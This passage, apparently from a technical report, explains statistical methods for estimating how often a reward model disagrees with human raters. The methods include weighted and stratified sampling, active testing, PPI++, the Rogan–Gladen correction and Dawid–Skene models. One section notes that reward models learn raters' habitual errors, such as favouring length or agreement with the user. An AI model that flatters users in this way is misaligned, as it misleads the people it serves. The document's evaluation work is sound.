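where the sum runs over the drawn pairs. Dividing by the probability makes a rarely chosen pair count for more. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true rate of the pool, provided that every pair has some chance of selection. Its variance is

(1/n) × [(1/N²) × Σ e_i/q_i − p²],

where this sum runs over the whole pool and p is the overall rate. If every q_i is 1/N, this reduces to the p(1 − p)/n of a simple random sample.

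A developer can't choose only the pairs on which the reward model and the rater disagree, which would be ideal, because these aren't known before labeling. With only a predicted chance of disagreement for each pair, the best q_i is proportional to the square root of that chance. In the example, small-margin pairs are then 1.47 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, medium-margin pairs 1.03 times and large-margin pairs 0.49 times. The standard error is 1.94 points, slightly worse than under Neyman allocation, because the number of labels in each stratum is again random. Individual probabilities are worth using only if they distinguish between pairs in the same stratum.

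Allocating labels by expected disagreement rates can make the estimate less precise if those expectations are wrong. Suppose the developer believes that large-margin pairs have a disagreement rate of 0.05% when the true rate is 5%. About seven of the 400 labels will go to those pairs, and each will count nearly 18 times as much as a label in a simple random sample. A single disagreement among the seven raises the estimated rate by 4.4 percentage points, but about 70% of the time there will be none. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 3.0 percentage points, far larger than with simple random sampling.

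The largest saving comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which reached about the same error as uniform sampling with roughly a thirtieth of the samples. The study tested written descriptions of what individual neurons in image recognition networks respond to. It measured how well a neuron's activity correlated with the presence of the described concept, such as a lizard, as judged by crowd workers. Most concepts appear in so few images that a random sample may contain none. The researchers therefore used an inexpensive image model to guess where the concept appeared, sampled images more often if they had a likely match and unusual neuron activity, and corrected the estimate for the unequal sampling probabilities.

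That figure held in a simulation and in a real test with five neurons, 300 images and nine workers per image, even though the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. It does not apply at ordinary disagreement rates, because those disagreements are not rare. A similar figure would require very concentrated errors. For example, if a reward model were wrong on half of a known 1% of pairs and on one in 10,000 of the rest, Neyman allocation would need about 23 times fewer labels than random sampling, provided the labels were almost perfect.

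### Active testing

Active testing also chooses pairs with unequal probabilities, but it can revise those probabilities as labels arrive. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the human label. The method is more likely to choose pairs on which the tested model should do badly according to these predictions. Because it never draws the same pair twice and can change the probabilities at every step, the weights are more complicated than before.

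Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use weights from an estimator called LURE. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N pairs, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the method chose that pair from those remaining. The estimate is the average of the results multiplied by their weights. If the choice was uniform, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A pair chosen with twice that probability has a weight of about one half while the labels cover only a small part of the pool. If the developer labels the whole pool, every weight is 1, since there is nothing left to correct.

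Berrada and colleagues used the method to estimate how well versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 classified texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews. To save computation, they gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not update it as new labels came in. Active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32% for budgets of up to 400 labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to choose texts for testing a model with 70 billion.

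The study measured logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and varies much more from item to item than a yes-or-no disagreement. This probably left more room for improvement than measuring a reward model's disagreement rate would.

Active testing clearly failed in only one case, on the film reviews with the larger surrogate. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of 45 reviews on which the tested model had a very high loss, 75% were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts a low loss for such a review, so the review is rarely chosen, and when it is, its large loss is multiplied by a large weight. Removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem. A developer measuring disagreement with human raters can't do that, because removing the labels that look wrong would also remove many of the disagreements.

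In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, where models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a category, two versions of LURE failed to beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were difficult for the tested model, and the weights on those questions dominated the estimate. The researchers therefore turned to Neyman allocation, which is less sensitive to such mistakes because they average out over the many items in a stratum.

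In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) occasionally choose the next item uniformly at random. This limits the weights and guarantees that every remaining item has a positive probability of being chosen. They combine LURE with a prediction-powered correction based on easily obtained machine predictions, and report lower errors than earlier methods on numerical tables and images.

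A fair test should compare active methods with stratified sampling as well as with random sampling. When Liu, Zou and colleagues did this on their 19 question-answering systems, the active method RobustASI beat its own uniform-sampling version on 18 of them but beat stratified sampling with proportional allocation on only four. To use an active method on a reward model, a developer would also need a surrogate that predicts when raters will contradict the reward model, and would have to redo its predictions for each check during training. Stratifying by margin is easier to use and explain, so it is the better default until someone demonstrates a clear gain from active methods on preference labels.

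### Unbiased estimates or the lowest error

All the weighted designs so far aim for estimates that are right on average. Unell and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal when labels are very scarce, because an unbiased estimate from ten labels can vary so much that it is useless. What matters is the total error, and for the mean squared error this is

mean squared error = variance + bias².

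Suppose that, with 50 labels, a random sample has a standard error of 6.0 points, as in the example, and a biased method has a standard error of 4 points and a bias of 2 points. The biased method's typical error is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points, which is lower than the random sample's. If the bias stays the same as labels are added, the biased method remains better up to about 250 labels. With 2,000 labels, its typical error is 2.1 points, while the random sample's is less than 1 point.

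Metric Match is a method for estimating how well a machine judge's scores correlate with human ratings. It draws 20 random subsets of the pool, each as large as the developer can afford to have labeled. It then calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with those of several other language models, both in each subset and in the whole pool. This step costs little. Human raters label only the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the whole pool. The assumption is that a subset that represents the pool well in comparisons between models will also do so in comparisons with people.

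Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match on 15 sets of human ratings of texts such as stories and medical summaries, using five judges and between 5 and 50 labels. Compared with random selection, it lowered the average estimation error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer annotations for the same error. When errors were averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match had the lower error in 83.8% of comparisons. A developer would run only one trial, and in single trials it had the lower error only 53.8% of the time. Most of the benefit came with very few labels, and at 50 labels the two methods were about equally likely to have the lower error in a single trial.

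Metric Match also did better than stratified sampling, but that comparison is weak evidence about the stratified designs above. The stratified baseline took equal numbers of texts from each range of judge scores and did not weight the results by the size of each range, which introduced a bias.

The case for unbiased designs is that a bias can't be detected from the data. A developer who uses Metric Match doesn't know whether the bias is half a point or five, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for it. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that fill in missing labels with a model's predictions. These methods can be accurate with very few labels and a good model, but their bias matters more as the labeling budget grows. When Berrada and colleagues tried such a method with their fixed surrogate, it did well on one dataset but much worse than LURE on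 the others.

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to answer the question. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 ways of combining human and machine labels in social science research. Statistical corrections for the machine's errors reduced false findings to the expected level but made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects.

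The method for selecting pairs to estimate a reward model's disagreement rate should depend on the number of labels and how the developer will use the result. A method like Metric Match is reasonable for a developer who has 20 specialist labels and is deciding whether to continue a project, although nobody has yet tested it on disagreement rates. With several hundred labels, the variance is small enough that an unknown bias could be the larger error. A developer who plans to publish the rate or compare it with a safety limit also needs a valid confidence interval, which favours a stratified random sample.

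## Can a machine judge replace some of the human labels?

A machine judge can replace some of the human labels, but rarely more than half. In the example below, adding the judge's verdicts on 9,600 pairs without human labels makes 400 human labels as informative as about 526. The judge can't replace people entirely, because it will miss any of the reward model's mistakes that it shares.

Let p be the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with people, and q the share on which it disagrees with a stronger machine judge. The developer wants to know p, but q is far cheaper to measure, at about a cent per pair. Suppose the developer has the judge label 10,000 pairs and has people label a random 400 of them, which form the calibration set. The reward model disagrees with people on 25% of the calibration set and with the judge on 17% of it. On the other 9,600 pairs, it disagrees with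 the judge on 18%.

### Why the judge's rate is biased

Suppose the calibration set breaks down as follows.

| | Judge contradicts reward model | Judge agrees with reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contradicts reward model | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Human agrees with reward model | 18 | 282 | 300 |
| Total | 68 | 332 | 400 |

For now, treat the human label as correct. Because each pair has only two outputs, the judge and the reward model agree whenever both are wrong. They share a mistake on 50 pairs, and q leaves out all of these. On 18 other pairs, only the judge is wrong, and q includes these even though people agree with the reward model. The bias is therefore

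q − p = (only the judge wrong) − (both wrong) = 4.5% − 12.5% = −8 percentage points.

The judge is wrong on 68 of the 400 pairs, or 17%, which matches its rate of disagreement with the reward model only by coincidence. If its mistakes were unrelated to the reward model's, q would be 33.5%, which is too high. Shared mistakes lower q, and q is too low when they outnumber the mistakes only the judge makes. This can easily happen if both models favour long or confident answers.

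Knowing how often the judge agrees with people is not enough to correct the bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with people at rate r can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. If a judge matches 83% of labels and p is 25%, q could be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

The bias can also put reward models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of pairs, and two reward models are right on all of those and some others, for totals of 75% and 85%. The judge disagrees with the weaker model on 5% of pairs and with the better one on 15%, so the better one looks worse. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses in this situation. They also used Llama 3 70B to rank ten leading models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Although the judge answered 79% of the questions correctly, its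 ranking differed greatly from the true one.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Two rates describe how well the judge detects the reward model's disagreements with people. Sensitivity is the share of those disagreements on which the judge also contradicts the reward model, here 50/100, or 50%. Specificity is the share of the other pairs on which the judge agrees with the reward model, here 282/300, or 94%. Youden's J combines them:

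J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.50 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.44.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 contradicts the reward model equally often whether or not people do, so its choices give no information about p. A judge can often agree with people and still have a J of 0. For instance, one that always agreed with the reward model would match 75% of the labels in the example, but its sensitivity would be 0 and its specificity 1.

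The judge contradicts the reward model either because people do too or by mistake, so

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = J × p + (1 − specificity).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to show that an imperfect judge's rate is too high when p is small and too low when p is large. With the rates in the example, the bias changes direction at p = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.50), or about 11%. Most reward models disagree with people more often than that, so this judge would make most of them look better than they are. It would also shrink a 10-point gap between two reward models to 4.4 points if its sensitivity and specificity were the same for both.

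### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (q + specificity − 1)/J = (0.18 + 0.94 − 1)/0.44 = 27.3%.

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the new pairs, but the disagreement rate may differ. Suppose the new pairs had a disagreement rate of 40% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. The judge would contradict the reward model on 23.6% of them, and the correction would give (0.236 − 0.06)/0.44, or 40%. Lee and colleagues recommend the method for this reason. They also provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about sensitivity, specificity and q. Sensitivity and specificity may still change when the judge is applied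 to a new model's outputs.

The drawback is that dividing by J magnifies errors. With a J of 0.44, a one-point error in the numerator becomes a 2.3-point error in the estimate. In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 points, which is less precise than the 2.2 points from using the 400 human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs and adds the average error that the calibration set reveals:

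estimate = 18% + (25% − 17%) = 26%.

PPI needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled pairs come from the same population. If the developer chooses the pairs for labelling at random, this assumption holds and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Without that assumption, the estimate can be biased. If the unlabelled pairs had a disagreement rate of 40%, as in the example above, PPI would give 23.6% + 8%, or 31.6%, which is far too low.

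The variance has one part for each set of pairs:

variance = q(1 − q)/N + (variance of the judge's error)/n,

where n is the number of labelled pairs and N the number of unlabelled ones. The judge's error on a pair is 0 if it matches the human label, and +1 or −1 if it does not. Its variance in the example is 0.164, slightly less than the 0.1875 of the human results themselves. The standard error is therefore 2.1 points instead of 2.2. A judge that chose at random would raise it to 3.3 points, so plain PPI can also be worse than using the labels alone.

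### PPI++

The tuned version gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a factor λ:

estimate = 25% + λ × (18% − 17%).

The judge contradicted the reward model slightly less often on the labelled pairs than elsewhere, so the random sample probably contains slightly too few disagreements. The factor λ determines how much to adjust for this. A value of 0 ignores the judge, and a value of 1 gives plain PPI. Writing out the variance and choosing the λ that minimises it gives

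λ = ρ × (s_p/s_q)/(1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine results on the labelled pairs, and s_p and s_q are their standard deviations. The correlation here is about 0.5, so λ is 0.5 × (0.433/0.376)/1.042, or 0.55, and the estimate is about 25.6%.

With this λ, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)).

The term in the last brackets is 1 − 0.25 × 0.96, or 0.76. The 400 human labels therefore give the same precision as 400/0.76, or about 526, would without the machine judge, and the 95% margin of error falls from 4.2 to 3.7 points.

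There is a simpler way to get the same estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no results, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to sorting the pairs by the judge's verdict and weighting each group by its size. People contradicted the reward model on 50 of the 68 pairs where the judge did (73.5%) and on 50 of the other 332 (15.1%). Across all 10,000 pairs, the judge contradicted the reward model on 17.96%, so the estimate is

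0.1796 × 73.5% + 0.8204 × 15.1% ≈ 25.6%.

Using the judge's verdict is like stratifying the sample by it. If the developer has already stratified the sample by margin, the judge improves the estimate only to the extent that it predicts disagreements that the margin does not.

### Which correction is most precise

The table compares the methods in the example.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human labels with the same precision |
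|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 25.0% | 2.2 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 27.3% | 3.8 points | about 130 |
| PPI | 26.0% | 2.1 points | about 440 |
| PPI++ | 25.6% | 1.9 points | about 526 |

Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds for large samples and any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen.

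If machine judgements are unlimited and the calibration set is a random sample, the variance formulas imply that Rogan–Gladen is as precise as n × ρ²/(1 − ρ²) human labels. PPI++ is as precise as n/(1 − ρ²), which is exactly n more, because it also uses the labels as direct evidence about p, while Rogan–Gladen uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates. Rogan–Gladen is better than human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, which means a correlation above about 0.71.

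The methods rank in the same order on real preference data. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per match-up. They estimated how often people preferred Claude, using 10% of the votes for calibration and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Youden's J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six combinations of judge and match-up, intervals based on the judge's uncorrected choices never contained the true rate.

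These results are a weak argument for using the judges at all. The ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide from 41 to 49 human labels alone, and the best correction produced valid intervals that were no narrower.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) audited the Rogan–Gladen approach and found that it rarely saves human labels. Eight models judged one another's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, the study compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it never saved labels.

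The comparison assumed ideal conditions for the judge. Machine judgements were free and unlimited, and the developer could divide the calibration labels between right and wrong answers in the best proportion without extra labelling to find out which were which. Even so, using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 took four times as many human labels as direct measurement, although Sonnet judged 84% of the answers correctly. The judge helped most when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In that case, direct measurement took 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge.

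Choi and colleagues tested correctness on multiple-choice questions, not preferences, and they did not test PPI++, but their figures still imply an upper limit on its benefit. If direct measurement needs R times as many labels as an ideally calibrated judge, the variance formulas imply that labels used with PPI++ are worth at most 1 + R times as many labels used alone. This factor is at most 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, and at most 2 in each of the 50 cases where the judge saved no labels.

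### The factor-of-two limit

Adding machine judgements eventually stops helping, because the developer still needs human labels to learn how the judge errs. With unlimited judgements, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.10 for a correlation ρ of 0.3, 1.33 for 0.5 and 1.96 for 0.7. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same randomly sampled yes-or-no data.

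The paper's main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. For a reward model, this means the judge agrees with people on at least half of the pairs, but no more often than the reward model does. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The best case for such a judge shows why. Suppose it catches every one of the reward model's mistakes. It makes at least as many mistakes of its own, and all of them must fall on pairs where the reward model is right. At least half of the pairs on which it contradicts the reward model are therefore false alarms. If the two models make equally many mistakes, the formula for the correlation gives

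ρ² = (1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)), and therefore 1/(1 − ρ²) = 2(1 − p).

The factor approaches 2 only as p approaches zero. If a reward model disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, a judge no better than the reward model can multiply the value of the labels by at most 1.5. At 40% disagreement, the limit is 1.2.

A judge that is more accurate than the reward model can exceed these limits. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is at most 2/ε when the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the reward model. In the example, the judge is wrong on 17% of pairs and the reward model on 25%, so ε is 0.68 and the limit is 2.9. The actual factor is only about 1.3, because the reward model also makes 50 of the judge's 68 mistakes. If they shared no mistakes, the factor would be about 1.85.

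In experiments, the factor was usually below 2 even when the judge was stronger than the model it evaluated. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, where experts compare chat models' answers, the factor was below 2 for all six models evaluated. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a probability raised the factor somewhat, but not above 2 for the strongest models.

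Dorner and colleagues note that a machine judge can replace more human labels when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. That exception is little help here, because a reward model and a machine judge have the same task, choosing between two outputs. To replace a large share of the labels, the judge must predict people's choices much better than the reward model does. On the PPE votes, GPT-4o disagreed with people 32.3% of the time, more often than the best reward models of 2025. Newer judges may do better, but disagreement among raters limits how well any judge can predict a single label.

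### When the calibration set is small

Angelopoulos and colleagues' guarantee that PPI++ always improves on the labels alone applies only to large samples. With few labels, the developer has to estimate λ from the same scarce data, and a bad estimate adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy a judge needs to make up for this. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400. For yes-or-no results, the threshold also depends on the judge's error rates. In one illustration covering a range of plausible judges, PPI++ was the best method across the whole range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20.

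Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the rate also introduces a small bias and tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy, cross-fitting. The developer splits the labels in half, chooses λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Cross-fitting raises the required correlation for normally distributed data to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 400. With several hundred labels, the increase is small enough that cross-fitting is the better default.

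Another approach accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) jointly estimates the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate (one minus specificity). It chooses the values that make all the human and machine results most probable, but restricts the judge's two rates to ranges based on the calibration set, so that the estimate doesn't rely on an implausibly good or bad judge. By default, these ranges are 75% credible intervals, which contain the rate with 75% probability given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. In the example, sensitivity would have to lie between about 44% and 56%, and the false-positive rate between about 5% and 8%.

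Shen and colleagues tested the bounds on estimates of a toxic-comment classifier's error rate and of the share of unsafe answers from a language model. The bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. If that reduction came entirely from lower variance, it would be equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and sets bounds for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, mostly when labels were scarce.

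The true rates may lie outside the bounds. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the judge's rates at the wrong values causes a bias that adding labels does not remove. Their intervals narrow as labels are added, which should reduce this risk, but the proofs do not cover intervals based on the same labels as the estimate. For a published error rate, I would still choose PPI++, because its confidence intervals have better theoretical support.

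Several judges can be more informative than one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used labelled pairs to learn how far to trust each judge in a panel, then compared keeping every judge with keeping only the most accurate ones. On RewardBench 2, all 174 reward models together gave better probability estimates than the best five. Even a judge that is wrong 70% of the time is useful once the developer knows this, because reversing its choices makes it right 70% of the time. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* extends PPI to several sources that differ in cost and quality, and reports lower errors than existing methods in three evaluations of language models.

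### When the correction is worth using

How much a machine judge saves depends on the price of a human label and the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the number of human labels needed, with a judge, to match the precision of a larger sample labelled entirely by people. If 400 human labels would be enough without a judge, and the correlation is 0.5, the developer needs 316 with machine judgements on 2,000 pairs, or 303 with machine judgements on 10,000. At that correlation, no number of machine judgements can reduce the human labels needed below 400 × (1 − 0.5²), or 300.

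At one cent per judgement, 10,000 machine judgements cost $100 and save 97 human labels. At the crowd price of $1.30 per label, those labels are worth about $126, so the developer gains only about $26. Judging only 2,000 pairs costs $20 and saves 84 labels worth $109, which may still not justify the extra work. At the top specialist price of $41.67 per label, the 97 labels are worth about $4,000.

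In the audit by Choi and colleagues, savings also depended on the price of a human label. In the six cases where the judge could save labels, it reduced the total cost only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Four of the thresholds were below $1, so the judge would have saved money in those cases with crowd labels at $1.30 each.

A developer can find out whether a judge is useful by running it on pairs that already have human labels. If the correlation is below 0.3, the judge would save less than 10% of the labels, and a simple random or stratified sample is easier to explain. PPI++ is usually worth using if the correlation is at least 0.5, labels are expensive, and there are at least 50 of them. The developer should report the estimate from the human labels alone next to the corrected one. If the two differ by much more than their standard errors,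 the labelled pairs may not be a random sample of the pool.

For rare errors, a judge can be more useful for choosing which pairs to label than for correcting the estimate afterwards. Suppose the reward model makes a safety error on 1% of pairs, and a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Most of the pairs it flags are false alarms, and the correlation between its flags and the actual errors is only 0.32. Correcting the estimate with PPI++ saves about 10% of the labels. Treating flagged and unflagged pairs as separate strata, and dividing the labels between them by Neyman allocation, saves about 60%.

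## What can be said when both the reward model and the raters may be wrong?

A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the reward model or the rater is wrong. If the two disagree on 30% of pairs and raters are wrong on 16.8%, the reward model's error rate could be anywhere from 13.2% to 46.8%, depending on how often both are wrong about the same pair. The most reliable way to find out is to have experts review a random sample of pairs, including pairs where the two agree.

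### How the two error rates combine

Assume for now that every pair has a correct answer. The reward model and the rater then disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they have chosen the same output and the mistake is invisible. Adding the two error rates counts those pairs twice, although none of them is a disagreement, so

disagreement rate = reward model error + rater error − 2 × P(both wrong).

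Let s be the share of the rater's mistakes that the reward model repeats. P(both wrong) is then s × rater error, and rearranging gives

reward model error = disagreement rate + rater error × (2s − 1).

Suppose the disagreement rate is 30% and the rater error is 16.8%, the earlier figure for raters who agree on 72% of equally ambiguous pairs, taking the majority to be right. If the reward model repeats none of the raters' mistakes, its error rate is 30 − 16.8 = 13.2%. If it repeats all of them, the rate is 46.8%. If the mistakes are independent, s equals the reward model's own error rate, and solving the equation gives

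(0.30 − 0.168)/(1 − 2 × 0.168) = 0.199, or 19.9%.

More labels would make the 30% more precise but would not narrow the range. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives an example in which the labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier matches the labels on 90% of items. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items also matches 90% of the labels if it repeats every wrong label and contradicts correct labels on another 10% of items.

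The formula also shows that the disagreement rate is an upper limit on the true error rate whenever s is below one half. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves more generally that agreement with imperfect human labels is a lower bound on a model's accuracy if, on the items that people get wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. To rely on this, a developer needs evidence about the pairs that raters misjudge, and ordinary labels don't identify those pairs.

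### Why a reward model repeats its raters' mistakes

The reward model's errors would plausibly be independent of the raters' errors if raters made only random slips, because a reward model can't learn from a pair's text when someone will click the wrong button. But it can learn raters' habitual errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often overweight length or agreement with the user and underweight factual correctness. It traces much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge the outputs accurately, and proposes changing the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well a rater can judge each pair.

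Suppose half of the raters' mistakes (8.4% of all pairs) come from a habit that the reward model has learned completely, and the other half are slips unrelated to the reward model's errors. A 30% disagreement rate then implies that the reward model's true error rate is 34.9%, compared with 19.9% if all the raters' mistakes were independent of the model's. Further training on the same raters' labels could lower the disagreement rate without correcting any of the habitual mistakes.

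Even a weaker correlation between the reward model's mistakes and the raters' mistakes is enough to matter. The table shows the reward model's true error rate at different correlations, with disagreement fixed at 30% and rater error at 16.8%.

| Correlation between mistakes | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 30.2% |
| 0.4 | 42.1% |

At a correlation of 0.2, allowing for rater error barely changes the estimated error rate of the reward model, because the mistakes it shares with raters, which go uncounted, offset the rater mistakes wrongly counted against it. The correlation can't be calculated from the disagreement rate. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) derives the agreement rate of two classifiers whose errors may be correlated, and points out that the correlation is a separate unknown from their error rates.

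### What a third source of judgement adds

With a third source, such as a machine judge, a developer can estimate all three error rates without knowing any correct answers, provided that the three make independent mistakes. For two independent sources with error rates e₁ and e₂, the disagreement formula becomes

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂),

where d₁₂ is the rate at which they disagree. Three sources give three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves

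(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃)/(1 − 2d₂₃).

Suppose the reward model disagrees with the rater on 30% of pairs and with the judge on 27%, and the rater and the judge disagree on 25%. For the reward model, the right-hand side is 0.40 × 0.46/0.50 = 0.368. Its square root is 0.607, so the error rate is (1 − 0.607)/2, or 19.7%. The same calculation gives 17.0% for the rater and 12.1% for the judge. Taking the positive square root assumes that each source is right more than half the time.

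One error rate per source is enough here because the order of the outputs is random. A medical test needs two, because it may miss a disease more often than it raises a false alarm. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the general method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority view, and estimates each source's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Three yes-or-no tests have eight combinations of results, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate six error rates and the share of positive cases.

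Two tests are enough if the developer can apply them to two populations, as Hui and Walter showed in 1980. In general, R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* uses this condition for tapeworm tests. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists the assumptions: the disease is more common in one population, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' mistakes are independent once the true state is known.

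These conditions are hard to meet with preference pairs. If the order of outputs is random, the first one is better half the time in every population. Always listing the stronger model's output first would make that share differ between an uneven match-up and a close one, but pairs from the uneven match-up are easier to judge, so the error rates would differ too.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons in medicine: tests may measure the same biomarker, or all of them may work less well on mild cases. Language models trained on similar text are like tests of the same biomarker, and close pairs are like mild cases. Each of the following explanations exactly fits the disagreement rates in the example (30%, 27% and 25%).

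| Whose mistakes are related | Reward model error | Rater error | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 19.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward model and judge (correlation 0.22) | 25.0% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| Reward model and rater (correlation 0.16) | 24.4% | 22.2% | 5.0% |

With random output order, the three disagreement rates contain all the information in the choices, so collecting more pairs can't show which row is right. If the reward model and the judge share mistakes, the standard three-source formula overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the rater's. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) proves this pattern for any two positively dependent sources and a third.

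*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the independence assumption by allowing sources to share causes of error that the researcher can observe and adjust for. If a bias toward long answers were the only cause of error shared by the reward model and the judge, comparing them on pairs with similar differences in length would restore independence. A factual error that both learned in training would be much harder to adjust for, because the developer may not know about it.

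### How independent real judges are

The Dawid–Skene method works well when annotators make independent mistakes, as it assumes. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which simulated such annotators, the method recovered the true labels 6 to 7 percentage points more accurately than a majority vote.

Real language models are much less independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. On RewardBench, their nine votes carried about as much information as 1.99 independent votes, and the majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli also used a language-inference dataset in which 100 people had judged how one sentence relates to another. When all nine models agreed on an item in that dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about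 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the dataset, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote.

People share mistakes too, but less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on such items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem on preference pairs. They made ten judges by giving each of five open models two different prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so ten votes carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Treating every vote as a separate observation changed the conclusion of some comparisons. In 100-pair samples from one category, a difference appeared significant 79% of the time when they counted every vote, but only 52% when they counted each pair once.

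Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The frontier models' errors were nearly uncorrelated with the open models' (0.07), so a weaker judge of a different kind may add more information than another strong one.

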